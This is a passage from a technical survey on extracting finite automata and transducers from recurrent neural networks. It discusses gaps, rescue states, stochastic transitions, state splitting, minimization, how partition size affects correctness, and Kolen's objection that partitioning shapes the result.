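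### Gaps and the rescue state

Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with both conflicts and gaps. Their data came from a 1950s primary-school reader. They replaced each word with a category such as noun or verb and marked the sentence boundaries, which turned 106 sentences into a sequence of 643 items in ten categories. A simple recurrent network with nine hidden neurons learned to predict the next category correctly 69 per cent of the time.

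They clustered the network's hidden states with k-means and built ten automata with between 6 and 22 states. For each state and category, they kept the most frequent next state and the most frequent prediction. They then tested the automata on the same 643 items.

In this test, the automaton sometimes had no transition for the next category, even though the transition table covered every step the network had taken on this text. After a majority vote, the automaton sometimes enters a different state from the network, and the next category may never have occurred in that state. Such gaps affected between 0.5 and 4.2 per cent of the steps. At each gap, the automaton jumped to a fixed "rescue state" and predicted a noun, the most common category. By default, the rescue state was the one whose inputs came earliest in the sentence on average.

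Accuracy rose from 43 per cent with 6 states to 60 per cent with 18, and adding more states did not improve it. Since the network scored 69 per cent, the 18-state automaton must have disagreed with it on at least 9 per cent of the steps. A trigram model, which predicts each category from the previous two, scored 62 per cent with only 42 rules, compared with the automaton's 62 transitions. Schellhammer and colleagues considered the automaton easier to understand. For example, the 8-state version enters one of three states after a noun, depending on how far into the sentence the noun comes.

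They also removed the rarest transitions from the 10-state automaton, those that had occurred about five times or fewer. This left 23 of its 45 transitions and raised the share of gaps from 1.7 to 10.3 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 53 to 52 per cent. On steps without a gap, accuracy was 51 per cent, which implies that the default guess of a noun was right for more than half of the gaps, even though nouns made up only 30 per cent of the text.

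The choice of rescue state made a modest difference. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 54 per cent across the ten possible choices, and the choice with the fewest gaps scored only 50 per cent. A rescue state is useful for prediction, but it adds behaviour that nobody has observed in the network.

If the network is still available, one can fill a gap in the transitions by testing the network. In the example with three regions, one would take a string that led to C, append a 1, and see which region the network enters. Jacobsson suggested this kind of test for rare or uncertain rules.

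### Keeping the counts as probabilities

A stochastic machine keeps all the transitions instead of choosing one. In the example, symbol 0 leads from A to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. The network itself is deterministic, so these probabilities reflect information that the partition has lost.

The lost information can matter a great deal. The one-neuron network, for example, accepts the strings that end in 1. If its range is badly cut at 0.9, two thirds of the visits to the lower region on long random strings come after a 0 and one third after a single 1. From the lower region, symbol 1 therefore leads back to the same region with probability 2/3 and to the upper region with probability 1/3. The network rejects two thirds of the hidden states in the lower region and accepts all those in the upper one. Majority votes then produce an automaton that never leaves the lower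 region and rejects every string.

The stochastic machine does better with the same counts. After a 0, it is certainly in the lower region, where the chance of acceptance is 1/3. After a 1, it is in the upper region with probability at least 1/3, so the chance of acceptance is at least 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If we accept a string whenever this chance is above one half, we accept exactly the strings that end in 1. Here the probabilities preserve a difference that is lost in the votes, but they won't always make up for a bad partition.

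Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, used probabilities for networks that classify text. They applied k-means to the network's outputs after each word, rather than to its hidden states. For each word σ, they counted the transitions T(i, j) from cluster i to cluster j and set

E(i, j) = T(i, j) / Σₖ T(i, k)

This fails if the network never read σ in cluster i, because the sum is 0. Such gaps are rare with two symbols but very common with a large vocabulary. One of their datasets contains 205,927 words, of which 20,317 are distinct. From Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, they estimated that about half of the distinct words occur at most twice. Most clusters therefore have no observed transition for such a word.

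Filling missing transitions with zeros makes the machine's probabilities vanish when it reads rare words. Spreading the probability evenly over all clusters avoids this, but the transition then doesn't depend on the word. Wei and colleagues instead estimated missing transitions from the same word's transitions in other clusters, giving more weight to clusters with similar centres. The machine follows this estimate with probability β. With probability 1 − β it stays in its current state, because many words hardly change the network's output.

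In the example, C has a gap on symbol 1. Both A and B always lead to A on that symbol, so the borrowed evidence points to A whatever the distances between centres. Wei and colleagues chose β according to how often the network stayed in the same cluster, which here is 140 of 310 transitions, or 45 per cent. Setting 1 − β to this share gives a 55 per cent chance of moving from C to A and 45 per cent of staying in C. Wei and colleagues report that their method agreed with the networks better than earlier methods did. They also created extra sentences to record more transitions, as did a follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023).

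Another option is to train a network that has few hidden states to begin with. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, gave the network k centres, which it learns along with its weights. After each symbol, it computes an ordinary vector u and then a probability for each centre sᵢ:

αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

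The next hidden state is either one centre chosen with these probabilities or the average of all the centres weighted by them. When τ is small, almost all the weight goes to one centre, and each region contains practically a single point, so conflicts are unlikely. On Tomita language 1, a GRU of this kind had ten centres available but, for τ up to 1, used only as many as the minimal automaton has states. Like the rounding that Zeng and colleagues built into training, this method cannot help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

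### Splitting states to build transducers

Ginn and colleagues resolve the larger conflicts by splitting states and the smaller ones by discarding transitions. They extract transducers, so two transitions can conflict in their output as well as in their next state. After clustering the hidden states with k-means, they proceed as follows:

1. Begin at the start state and work through the states that follow it. For each symbol, list the combinations of output and next state that occur more often than a chosen threshold.
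2. If there is only one such combination, keep it and drop the rarer ones.
3. If there are several, train a classifier to tell apart the hidden states behind them, and split the state accordingly. The classifier is a support vector machine or logistic regression.
4. Check again every state that leads to the one just split, because its transitions may now go to different parts.
5. When no conflicts above the threshold remain, remove the states that no string reaches, and minimize.

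With a threshold of 20, the conflict in the table of counts has the same outcome as a majority vote, because the 10 transitions to C are too few to cause a split. With a threshold of 5, A splits in two, and the transitions on symbol 1 from A and B, which led to A, then have to be sorted between its two parts.

Weiss and colleagues, whose method inspired this one, split a region only after using the network to confirm that the difference affects a later decision. Ginn and colleagues skip this test, so they may split states unnecessarily and rely on minimization to merge them again.

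The transducers were tested on three tasks. Inflection turns a word with grammatical tags into the right form, such as "runs" for "run" in the third person singular. Pronunciation turns a written word into its sounds. Historical spelling modernizes words, for example by changing "thaire" to "their". The baseline is OSTIA, an older algorithm that builds a prefix tree and merges states unless a merge contradicts a training example. An output counts as correct only if it matches the expected output exactly.

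| Task | Languages | Average accuracy | Range | Average for OSTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 38–99% | 16% |
| Pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6–60% | 6% |
| Historical spelling | 7 | 51% | 21–80% | 44% |

Hand-written transducers averaged 90 per cent on the inflection task, but each took an expert about 40 hours to write. On historical spelling, OSTIA was better for three of the seven languages. Leaving every word unchanged would have scored 37 per cent on average.

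Pronunciation is difficult partly because a letter's sound can depend on the letters after it. The "c" sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but the network has the same hidden state when it reads that first letter in either word. The training data therefore give two outputs for the same hidden state and symbol. No partition can resolve this conflict, because it can't separate identical states. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output until the next letter is known, or using a network that reads in both directions.

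They reduced gaps by running the network on artificial strings as well as the training data. For inflection they recombined words and tags, and for the other tasks they generated strings from short letter sequences found in the training data. Without these strings, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points on three of the four datasets they tried and rose slightly on the fourth. None of their ablations removes the splitting step, so it's unclear how much that step contributes to accuracy.

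### Minimization by partition refinement

The raw automaton often has several states that do the same job. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, for instance, the automaton from a network trained on Tomita language 3 had eight states, some of them equivalent. Minimization finds such states and merges them:

1. Remove every state that no string reaches from the start state.
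2. Divide the remaining states into two blocks, accepting and rejecting.
3. If some symbol leads from two states in the same block to different blocks, put those two states in separate blocks.
4. Repeat step 3 until no block needs splitting. Each block becomes one state of the minimal automaton.

Blair and Pollack's procedure for finding an exact partition follows the same logic as minimization, but it splits regions that contain infinitely many hidden states. Minimization works on a finite list of states, so it always ends. Hopcroft's 1971 version takes time proportional to n log n for n states and a fixed alphabet.

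Take the one-neuron network with its range cut into ten equal intervals. Search starts at 0 and finds four of them:

| Interval starting at | Representative | Next interval on 0 | Next interval on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |

The first division puts the intervals at 0 and 0.1 in the rejecting block and those at 0.8 and 0.9 in the accepting block. From all four intervals, symbol 0 leads to the rejecting block and symbol 1 to the accepting block. Neither block needs splitting, so the minimal automaton has two states. The raw automaton also recorded the second-to-last symbol, which doesn't affect whether a string is accepted.

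The four-state automaton for strings without 000 needs two more rounds, which separate its three accepting states in the same order as Blair and Pollack's procedure did. All four states end up in different blocks, so that automaton was already minimal.

After the first division, two states share a block if the empty string doesn't distinguish them. Each further round takes into account continuations one symbol longer. When the blocks stop changing, no continuation of any length can distinguish two states in the same block, so merging them leaves the language unchanged.

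Minimization therefore differs from the state merging of Merrill and Tsilivis, which can change how the automaton treats new strings. They point out that minimizing a prefix tree without first merging its states would not help it generalize. The smaller automaton would accept the same finite set of strings as the tree.

Wang and colleagues expected minimization to remove the small clusters that k-means forms around outliers. Minimization removes such a cluster if no transition leads to it after the majority vote, or if it is equivalent to another state. But a cluster with few recorded transitions can easily get a wrong one, and minimization then treats it as a distinct state.

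An automaton with missing transitions needs a rule for them before it can be minimized, such as sending them all to a dead state. In a stochastic machine, two states that should be equivalent will rarely have exactly the same estimated probabilities, so an exact comparison merges almost no states.

Minimization preserves the extracted automaton's errors. Suppose a wrong vote marks the interval at 0.1 as accepting. The first division then groups it with the intervals at 0.8 and 0.9. Symbol 0 leads from the interval at 0.1 to the rejecting block but from the other two to the accepting block, so a later division puts it in its own block. The minimal automaton has three states instead of two and wrongly accepts every string that ends in 10.

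An error doesn't always result in an extra state after minimization. For the two-neuron counter, a grid with two intervals per neuron gives a wrong automaton that minimizes to three states, the same number as the correct one.

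## How the number and placement of regions determine size and correctness

The size of an extracted automaton is easy to misread, because a partition can change it in three ways:

- With too few regions, hidden states that the network treats differently share a region, and the automaton is wrong.
- With more regions than necessary, the raw automaton grows, but minimization can still reduce it to the correct one.
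- With very fine regions, the automaton can record a slow drift in the hidden state that a coarser partition would ignore. It becomes large, and minimization cannot shrink it much, because the drift eventually changes the network's decisions.

A language whose minimal automaton has n states needs at least n regions, and Wang and colleagues never obtained the correct automaton with k smaller than n. Even n regions are not enough if their boundaries are in the wrong places.

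### Surplus regions

The 1991 curves from Giles and colleagues for Tomita language 4 (strings without 000) show that surplus regions were harmless once the network had learned the language, because minimization then left four states for every q. In the middle of training, however, a larger q gave more states even after minimization. Minimal automata of different sizes accept different languages, and the network accepts only one language at any moment, so at most one of those automata could match it exactly.

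Surplus states that survive minimization can still be harmless if only some inputs matter. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained recurrent networks to do arithmetic on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The training data contained what a hand-written finite-state machine, the "expert", read, wrote and did on the same task, but not its states.

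To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues ran the trained network on random inputs and linked any two hidden states less than a distance ε apart. Each connected group became a state of the machine, which amounts to single-linkage clustering cut at height ε. They then merged groups to remove transition conflicts. If merging led to a contradiction, they halved ε and started again.

The extracted machines had more states than their experts: 22 versus 11 for binary addition, 61 versus 32 for binary multiplication, and 44 versus 15 for a machine that can simulate any Turing machine (a standard model of a general computer). Papazov and colleagues used proofs generated by the AI model GPT-6 Astra to show that each extracted machine takes exactly the same steps as its expert on every valid input. The extra states can remain partly because these machines have no transitions for situations that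 never arose, whereas the theorem that the minimal automaton is unique applies to complete automata that must be right on every string.

The Cebuano transducer of Ginn and colleagues may be a similar case. It has 280 states, while the expert's has 30. Their minimization treats each pair of input and output as a single symbol, so two transducers that produce the same words count as different if one writes some letters a step earlier or later. Some of the 250 extra states could come from such differences, but the two transducers may also disagree on words outside the test set, even though they are equally accurate on the test words.

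### Regions fine enough to record drift

The drifting neuron with the update h′ = g(8h − 5.1) for each 0 shows how a finer grid can make an automaton worse. Suppose the only symbol is 0, the neuron starts at 0.95, and the network accepts if h is above 0.5. It should accept every run of 0s, but h falls below 0.5 after 25 of them and stays there. Breadth-first search on equal intervals gives:

| q | States before minimization | States after minimization | Runs of 0s accepted |
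|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | all |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | all |
| 200 | 29 | 26 | up to 24 symbols |

With q = 100, the fourth and fifth 0s take h to 0.889 and 0.882, which are in the same interval, so the search draws a loop and stops following the drift. With q = 200, every step leads to a new interval until h is close to 0, so the automaton counts the 0s and rejects after the 25th.

The 26-state automaton agrees with the network on every string, so it reproduces the network's errors on the intended language. The one-state automaton has perfect accuracy on that language but poor fidelity to the network.

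### The smallest consistent automaton

Different values of q can give different automata that all classify the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles examined how to choose among them. They generated a random minimal automaton with ten states and listed 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, alternating between members and non-members of its language. They used the first 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 strings as five training sets. For each set, they trained 25 second-order networks with eight hidden neurons and extracted an automaton from every network for each q from 2 to 10. They discarded the automata that misclassified any training strings, including some extracted with q = 2 or 3.

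In one example, the automata extracted with q = 3, 6 and 8 were all consistent with the training set, but only the one for q = 3 was the true automaton. The other two made errors on new strings. The automaton for q = 8 made fewer errors than the one for q = 6, so errors don't always increase with q.

The table gives the average error rates on all strings of up to 15 symbols, on 1,000 random strings of length 100, and on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

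| Training strings | Test length | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | up to 15 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 0.52% |
| 700 | 100 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
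| 300 | 100 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | up to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 100 | 48.50% | 38.52% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | up to 15 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 38.54% |
| 50 | 100 | 61.17% | 42.91% | 42.23% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 300 or more training strings, the smallest consistent automaton was clearly the best. Omlin and Giles suggest that larger automata overfit the training strings.

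The error rates on long strings also suggest drift. With 300, 700 or 1,000 training strings, the larger automata made far fewer errors than the networks on short strings, but almost as many on strings of length 1,000. This would happen if the larger automata had copied the networks' drift and the smallest had not. But similar error rates don't prove that the automata and networks misclassified the same strings, and Omlin and Giles did not measure fidelity.

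In their conclusion, Omlin and Giles write that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed" the network and the other automata, but their averages don't quite support this. With 50 training strings, the other automata did slightly better than the smallest one on all three tests, although the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap, as Omlin and Giles note earlier in the paper. With 100 training strings, the networks were marginally better than the smallest automata on short strings. These exceptions matter little, since no machine had learned much of the language in either case.

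Omlin and Giles propose trying q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stopping at the first consistent automaton. This needs no separate test set, so all the labelled strings can be used for training. In their experiments, the lowest consistent q always gave the automaton with the fewest states, but this is not guaranteed. The network that Blair and Pollack trained on language 5 is a counterexample.

Their rule favours accuracy. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59 per cent of the longest strings and the smallest automata only 0.02 per cent, so on average a network and its automaton disagreed on at least 4.57 per cent of them.

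### The smallest k that matches the network

In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017) clustered the hidden states of simple recurrent networks with k-means. They chose the smallest k for which the extracted automaton agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of validation strings, and they kept the start state separate from the clusters.

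The method was tested on three languages. It recovered the correct automata for repetitions of 01 and for strings that end in 100. The network for the latter had five well-separated clusters, although the minimal automaton has only four states.

The third language was a simplified grammar of English word categories. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb, optionally followed by another noun phrase. A noun phrase consists of at most one determiner, such as "the", then any number of adjectives, then a noun. The extracted automaton classified 99.6 per cent of test strings correctly, but it accepted the ungrammatical "The the boy stands".

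Cohen and colleagues treat such sentences as mistakes of the network and suggest retraining it on them. But the partition may have caused the mistakes, because the network had reached 100 per cent accuracy on the synthetic data and the rule allows disagreement on up to 1 per cent of strings. Running the network on these sentences would show whether the mistakes came from the network or the partition.

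The researchers saw no transition conflicts in any experiment. They also found that a network's hidden state sometimes returned to exactly the same vector, which they consider possible evidence that the network had learned a rule for strings of any length. With such cycles, even a very fine partition would show no drift.

Requiring 99 per cent agreement doesn't ensure that the automaton has the right structure, because a rare kind of string can depend on a state that the automaton lacks. Adding one more cluster might not create that state.

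### A network with no exact partition

For some networks, no finite number of regions is enough. Consider a single neuron with the update

h′ = (h + x)/2

where x is again 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. It starts at 0, and the network accepts if h is above 1/√2, an irrational number close to 0.7071. The first neuron of the two-neuron counter had the same update, but its threshold was 2/3.

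Each new symbol becomes the first binary digit of h and moves the earlier digits one place to the right, so the digits of h are the string in reverse. For example, after the string 1101, h is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The network compares h with the threshold, which begins 0.10110101 in binary.

Suppose we divide the range of h into 2ᵐ equal intervals. The first m binary digits of h determine its interval. These digits are the last m symbols in reverse order, with 0s in place of any missing symbols. Every combination of m digits can occur, so the raw automaton has 2ᵐ states.

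Transitions do not conflict, because a new symbol adds a digit at the front and pushes out the last one, whatever the remaining digits of h are. Outputs conflict only in the interval that contains the threshold. Breadth-first search first enters each interval at its lower end, so it marks the interval containing the threshold as rejecting.

Minimization reduces the 2ᵐ states to at most m + 1. After k more symbols, the first k digits of the new h are those symbols in reverse order. If they differ from the first k digits of the threshold, they alone determine the result of the comparison. If they match, the result depends on whether the old hidden state is above a cut point given by the threshold's remaining digits. There is one such cut point for each k from 0 to m − 1, and these m cut points divide the intervals into at most m + 1 groups.

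| Intervals, and states before minimization | States after minimization | Disagreement with the network on long random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 32 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 64 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 256 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 512 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 1,024 | 11 | 0.1% |

The network itself has a cut point at the fractional part of 2ᵏ/√2 for every k. These cut points are all different because 1/√2 is irrational. Strings can lead to hidden states between any two of them, so the language has infinitely many Nerode classes and is not regular. With the threshold 2/3, the cut points alternate between 2/3 and 1/3, so the counter needs only three states.

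The minimal automata, each of which agrees with the network on all strings of m symbols or fewer, must therefore grow without limit as m increases. If their size stayed below some bound, the same automaton would recur for infinitely many values of m, because there are only finitely many automata below any given size. That automaton would agree with the network on every string, so the language would be regular.

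The update halves the distance between any two hidden states, so the network is a contraction and nearby states never diverge. But like the two-neuron counter, it has no gap around its threshold, so even a little noise can change its decisions.

### What the checks can miss

The weakest check is consistency with the training strings. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that reproduces every step of the expert's binary addition for numbers of up to three digits, and a 38-state machine that does the same for multiplication up to five digits. Both stop too early on larger numbers, so even complete training data up to these lengths cannot rule them out. Preferring the smallest consistent machine would help here, because the experts have only 11 and 32 states. With the irrational threshold, however, the same preference can select a wrong machine. The three-state automaton obtained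 from 4, 8 or 16 intervals accepts exactly the strings that end in 11. It agrees with the network on all 31 strings of up to four symbols, and its first error is to reject 11101, which the network accepts.

A test on held-out strings can easily miss rare disagreements between the automaton and the network. If the two disagree on a share p of random strings, a test with n random strings finds no disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 11-state automaton disagrees with the network on about 0.09 per cent of long random strings, so a test with 1,000 of them would find no disagreement about 41 per cent of the time. On such strings, the eight-state automaton from 128 intervals would already pass Cohen and colleagues' threshold of 99 per cent.

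The measured error rate also depends on the length of the held-out strings. In Omlin and Giles's experiment with 1,000 training strings, the larger consistent automata had an error rate of 0.18 per cent on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.41 per cent on strings of length 1,000. Few long random strings belong to a sparse language, so the test set should also include short ones.

Checking whether different values of q produce the same automaton requires no labelled strings. Jacobsson reports that Omlin, Giles and Miller took such agreement in 1992 as a sign that a network had generalized well. The irrational threshold gives a counterexample, since 4, 8 and 16 intervals all produce the same three-state automaton for a language that isn't regular. Agreement is better evidence if the grids have unrelated cuts. Here each grid halves the intervals of the previous one, and when the threshold's next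 binary digit is 1, the extra cut doesn't change the automaton.

One can also check whether the automaton stays the same as more hidden states are sampled. In one example from Papazov and colleagues, it stopped changing after 23 runs of the network. Their proof that the network behaves like the extracted automaton assumes that no further run would change the automaton, and they present the 23 runs only as finite evidence for this assumption.

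If the true automaton is known, the extracted one can be tested against it exactly. The test begins with the pair of start states and follows every symbol in both automata at once, recording each new pair of states it reaches. If a pair contains one accepting and one rejecting state, the automata accept different languages, and the symbols that led there form a counterexample. If there is no such pair, they accept the same language. For automata with m and n states, there are at most mn pairs to examine.

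Papazov and colleagues extend this idea to proofs about machines on a grid. For binary addition, they pair the states of the extracted machine with stages of the expert's procedure and check 50 transitions. They show separately that these stages cover every valid input. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such machines, an input length up to which testing is enough to decide whether the two are equivalent. This is because the grid is unbounded, which lets a finite-state machine carry out any computation. Equivalence is decidable, however, for ordinary transducers that only read a given string.

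An extracted automaton that matches the true automaton is accurate, but it may not be faithful to the network, which may still make mistakes on long strings. Comparing the extracted automaton with the network is much harder. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that Weiss and colleagues, whose method relies on such comparisons, thought exact comparisons were "likely to be intractable" and used approximate ones.

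### Kolen's objection

If the number of states depends on the partition, the automaton may describe the observer's choices as much as it describes the network. Kolen gives two arguments for this objection in *Fool's Gold*.

His first argument is that nearby hidden states can diverge. He illustrated it with a network that has three recurrent neurons and no input, and that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first neuron. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. The points all gave the same output at first, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits in the long run, and starting from a smaller ball only delays this.

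An extraction method would find transition conflicts in such a network. Kolen thinks it is probably intractable to tell whether these conflicts come from a nondeterministic system with few states or a deterministic one with many. This argument fits Jacobsson's experiments with a chaotic update, in which the extracted machines grew exponentially.

Kolen argues that the partition can also change the class of language. He describes a point that moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer who records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). One turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Over all possible speeds, these sequences form a context-free language, which a machine can recognize with a stack (a memory that gives access only to the most recently stored item). If the observer divides the circle into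 three parts instead, the sequences have three runs of nearly equal length and form a context-sensitive language, which needs a more powerful machine. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a system counts as a finite automaton.

The network with the irrational threshold illustrates the objection without any divergence. An observer who uses 4 intervals will report an automaton with 3 states, and one who uses 1,024 intervals will report 11 states for the same network.

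The example of the circle is less convincing for trained networks. Kolen gets his languages by pooling points that move at different speeds. With the circle divided into two parts, a single point produces at most three different sequences per turn, and a finite set of sequences is always regular. Jacobsson mentions another possible flaw, raised by Tino, that the observer divides time into steps as well as dividing the circle. A recurrent network already works in steps. Jacobsson still accepts that different ways of dividing a continuous space can give different results.

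### Growth as a warning sign

Casey's theorem is the main counterargument to Kolen. If a network works reliably under noise, it has sets of hidden states that correspond to the minimal automaton's states, whatever partition an observer chooses. The theorem doesn't cover Kolen's diverging network or the irrational threshold, and it is usually impossible to tell in advance whether it covers a given trained network.

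Blair and Pollack tested for regularity by measuring how the size of the extracted automaton depends on the partition. Strong growth on a finer lattice suggests a non-regular language. The table gives the size of the largest automaton on each lattice for networks that had learned Tomita's small training sets.

| Language | 200 × 200 points | 500 × 500 points | After further training, both lattices | States in the minimal automaton |
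|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | no sign of regularity by 10,000 epochs | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | no sign of regularity by 10,000 epochs | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | – | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | no sign of regularity by 10,000 epochs | 5 |

Five of the seven networks thus appeared to have learned their training strings with a non-regular language, and only two of the five later became regular. Blair and Pollack suggest that such a language may be simpler for a small network than the intended regular one.

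For language 4, the change happened within a single epoch. After 371 epochs, the network classified all its training strings correctly, but the fine lattice gave an automaton with 2,564 states. One epoch later, after the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004, the same lattice gave the correct four-state automaton. Since the extraction method was the same both times, the difference must have come from the network, which counts against the view that the observer's choices alone determine the result.

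Even if no finite automaton matches the network exactly, coarse approximations can establish facts about its behavior. From their first few approximations for language 2 (repetitions of 10), Blair and Pollack could conclude that the network rejected every string ending in 1 or 110 and accepted every nonempty repetition of 10.

The test can misclassify both regular and nonregular languages. For the irrational threshold, 4 intervals and 16 intervals both give three states, so someone who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the language was regular. Automata can also keep growing for a network that predicts a regular language perfectly, as they did for the six-letter language of "ba", "dii" and "guuu".

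Jacobsson describes a method by Vahed and Omlin that avoids partitioning by ignoring the hidden states. They recorded the network's decisions on all strings up to a certain length and gave these decisions to an older algorithm for learning automata. On networks trained with a random ten-state automaton, this method found the correct automaton more often than clustering did. The observer still has to choose the maximum length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with it.

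Jacobsson argues that practical work should ask how closely a given automaton approximates the network, rather than which class the network's language belongs to, because real data are finite and some finite automaton can always describe what the network does with them. Kolen himself accepts that the network's internal dynamics may not matter if an engineer uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network.
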